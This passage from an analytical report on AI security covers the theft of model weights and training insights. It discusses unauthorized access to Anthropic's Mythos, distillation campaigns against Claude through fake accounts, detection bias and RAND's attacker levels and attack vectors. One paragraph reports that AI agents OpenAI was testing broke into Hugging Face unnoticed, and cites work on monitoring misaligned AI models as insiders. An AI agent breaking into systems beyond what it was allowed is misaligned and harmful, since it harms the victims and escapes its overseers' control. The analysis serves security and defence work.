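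The group gained access to Mythos, but there is no public evidence that they copied its weights. Anthropic could therefore cut off their access, which Meta could not do to people who had downloaded LLaMA. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the model for harmless tasks rather than cyberattacks.

Much of this account comes from an unnamed person who gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that its own systems were affected. It does not seem to have published the outcome.

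Sources differ on the contractor's job, which affects how to classify the case. The Decoder described this person as a contractor for Anthropic, which would make them an insider in the narrow sense. The Next Web described someone employed by a contracting firm, which would make the firm a trusted recipient and the leak similar to the one at Mistral's customer. The other members of the group were outside attackers on either account. The stolen Mercor data also came from an outside attack, which followed a breach at another company, LiteLLM, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

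The group seems to have needed both the login details and the model's location. Anthropic or its contractor might have stopped the group by securing either one, so it would be misleading to call this simply an insider case or a break-in.

AI agents may make the categories even harder to apply. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI reportedly did not notice until after someone had notified the FBI (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). Pistillo, Stix and colleagues propose in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that the US government treat AI models with privileged access as potential insiders, and test and monitor them accordingly.

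### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model picks up some of the stronger model's ability, although the stronger model's weights never leave its developer's servers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

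In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without permission, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies used resellers, which spread requests over large networks of fake accounts and replaced any account Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

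DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished response, which produced examples for teaching another model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers to guide its own model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

These campaigns count as an outside route because, on Anthropic's account, the companies gained access by deception and needed no insider's help. They took outputs rather than weights, and a distilled model may not match the original. Distillation can still reduce the value of keeping weights secret, since a rival may care more about getting a similar model than an identical one.

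The known campaigns have since grown. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts between May and July 2026. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with about 700 in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentioned one distillation case that involved a model from Anthropic's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos.

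Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic, which already supported restricting chip exports to China, used the February accusations to argue for those restrictions. But Anthropic is not the only accuser. The National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI accused Moonshot later that month, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

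Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common, but objects to the fake accounts and the use of Claude to train competitors. Tian's point does not address those objections.

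### Detection bias

No one has publicly confirmed a theft of an unreleased frontier model's weights from a developer's own systems, by an insider or an outside attacker. In 2024, RAND counted at least one known leak, "and arguably two", of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing news reports on LLaMA and miqu. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights. The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief who wants to use a model quietly has good reason not to publish it.

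Some kinds of theft become public more often than others, so any count of known cases is distorted by detection bias. Weights posted online are already public. When a company sues an engineer, or prosecutors charge one, the court papers usually name the person and describe the files. But an intruder who copies data and leaves may never be noticed, and a company that does notice may decide not to tell anyone. OpenAI's break-in became public about 15 months after its employees heard of it, and only because two people spoke to a newspaper.

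This probably affects state operations most. RAND noted that most of the skilled groups behind long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how often advanced attacks happen.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the public knows of four insider thefts and one break-in. Suppose also that 40% of insider thefts become public, but only 5% of break-ins do. Dividing the known cases by these shares gives an estimate of the true numbers:

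- Insider thefts: 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10
- Break-ins: 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

The public record would then contain four times as many insider thefts as break-ins, even though only half as many had actually occurred. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The next table keeps the same known cases and changes only the share of insider thefts that become public.

| Insider thefts that become public | Break-ins that become public | Estimated insider thefts | Estimated break-ins |
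|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 5% | 40 | 20 |

There are four known insider thefts for each known break-in. Break-ins are actually more common only if an insider theft is more than four times as likely as a break-in to become public. That may well be true, but nobody has measured it.

Even if someone knew the percentages, one known break-in would be too few for a reliable estimate. If there were 20 break-ins and each independently had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance that none became public, and the same method would then give an estimate of zero. Exactly one known break-in would also be fairly unsurprising if the true number were 5 (a 20% chance) or 60 (about 15%).

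Insider thefts, like break-ins, can stay hidden. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's main uploads, and learned of them from a tip. An engineer who remembers a training method and uses it at a new job may leave no record. A company can also dismiss someone or reach a private settlement without telling the public. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024. By his account, the company said it was for leaking information unrelated to the break-in, but he called the dismissal politically motivated. Outsiders might never have heard of the matter if he had not discussed it.

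Some outside attacks are easy to find. Large-scale distillation requires millions of requests to the developer's own servers, which can log them. Companies may also be more willing to announce attacks that failed. In 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI employees. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said its security controls had blocked the emails before they reached employees' corporate accounts. The disclosure made OpenAI's security look good, unlike news of the forum break-in, which raised doubts about it.

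Break-ins, particularly by states, probably go undetected more often than insider thefts. But enough insider thefts may also have gone undetected to offset this difference, so we cannot tell from the number of known cases which is more common.

### Expert judgement

Security specialists sometimes know of incidents that never became public, so their opinions can partly fill the gaps in the record. But they cannot know about thefts that nobody discovered, and outsiders usually cannot check the private evidence behind their views.

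In its 2024 report on AI model weights, RAND sorted attackers into five levels of capability. The limits it gives on people, time and money are approximate and apply to a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with some expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers |
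| 3 | Ten professionals | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists | One year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

An employee acting alone has far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but RAND puts insiders and syndicates on the same third level, partly because an insider's access makes up for some of the difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reuse RAND's levels, explain that a robust defense against either one takes a comparable investment, although the precautions only partly overlap.

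The levels rank attackers by what they can do and roughly how much it costs to stop them, not by how often they attack. Insiders are two levels below the top, but that doesn't mean they matter less than leading states. Each level also includes the abilities of those below it, so a state at the fourth or fifth level can recruit an insider as well as break in.

RAND also rated how feasible 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, were for each level of attacker. Each score was the estimated chance that a single attempt would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and two who specialised in insider threats. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the final scores were rough averages of their opinions.

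Estimating the number of thefts requires knowing how often people try as well as how likely each attempt is to succeed. Bribing an engineer might work half the time, but spies who try it only twice in a decade can expect one success. If they attempt 100 break-ins, each with a 5% chance of success, they can expect five to succeed.

The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covered algorithmic insights and listed 44 attack vectors. It took 38 from the earlier framework and added six that are specific to insights:

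- former employees who share what they know
- elicitation, in which someone draws secrets out of an employee through seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later reveals secrets

The number of vectors in a category doesn't indicate its importance, because the authors could have split or combined the vectors differently. But participants in RAND's workshop consistently treated human intelligence as the most serious threat to insights. This category covers attacks that work by influencing people, including bribery, extortion, seduction and planting a spy as a job candidate.

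Human intelligence, the gathering of secrets from people, includes more than insider theft. A researcher who reveals a training method to a friendly stranger at a conference is the victim of an outside attacker, just like an employee fooled by a fake email. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described inadvertent leaks through casual conversations, presentations and social events as a major risk, so the experts' ranking partly reflects the threat from outsiders who know how to get employees to talk.

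The study's results also call for caution because a different group of experts could have ranked the threats differently. Ten experts took part at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten submitted their answers separately. Three of the twenty had expertise in human-intelligence attacks, while only one was an expert in AI research. The specialists in human-intelligence attacks may still have been right to stress a threat that others overlook.

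Participants gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale, so a high score can reflect broad agreement rather than a severe threat. If 16 of 20 experts say that an attack is feasible, for example, all 16 might still think it would rarely succeed. The researchers also held discussions and eight interviews, which can capture some of these distinctions. All of this is expert opinion rather than a count of real thefts, and the only well-documented theft of insights from OpenAI was a break-in.

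The ranking does not apply to weights, because a thief cannot get terabytes of numbers from a conversation or a photograph of a whiteboard. RAND's second security level for weights also requires a developer to keep them only on servers, which would hardly be possible for insights. A bribed engineer could still help steal weights, but would have to get the file out through the company's computer systems or carry it out on a physical device. Security measures such as limits on large transfers could stop that theft, though they would not stop an engineer from revealing insights in conversation.
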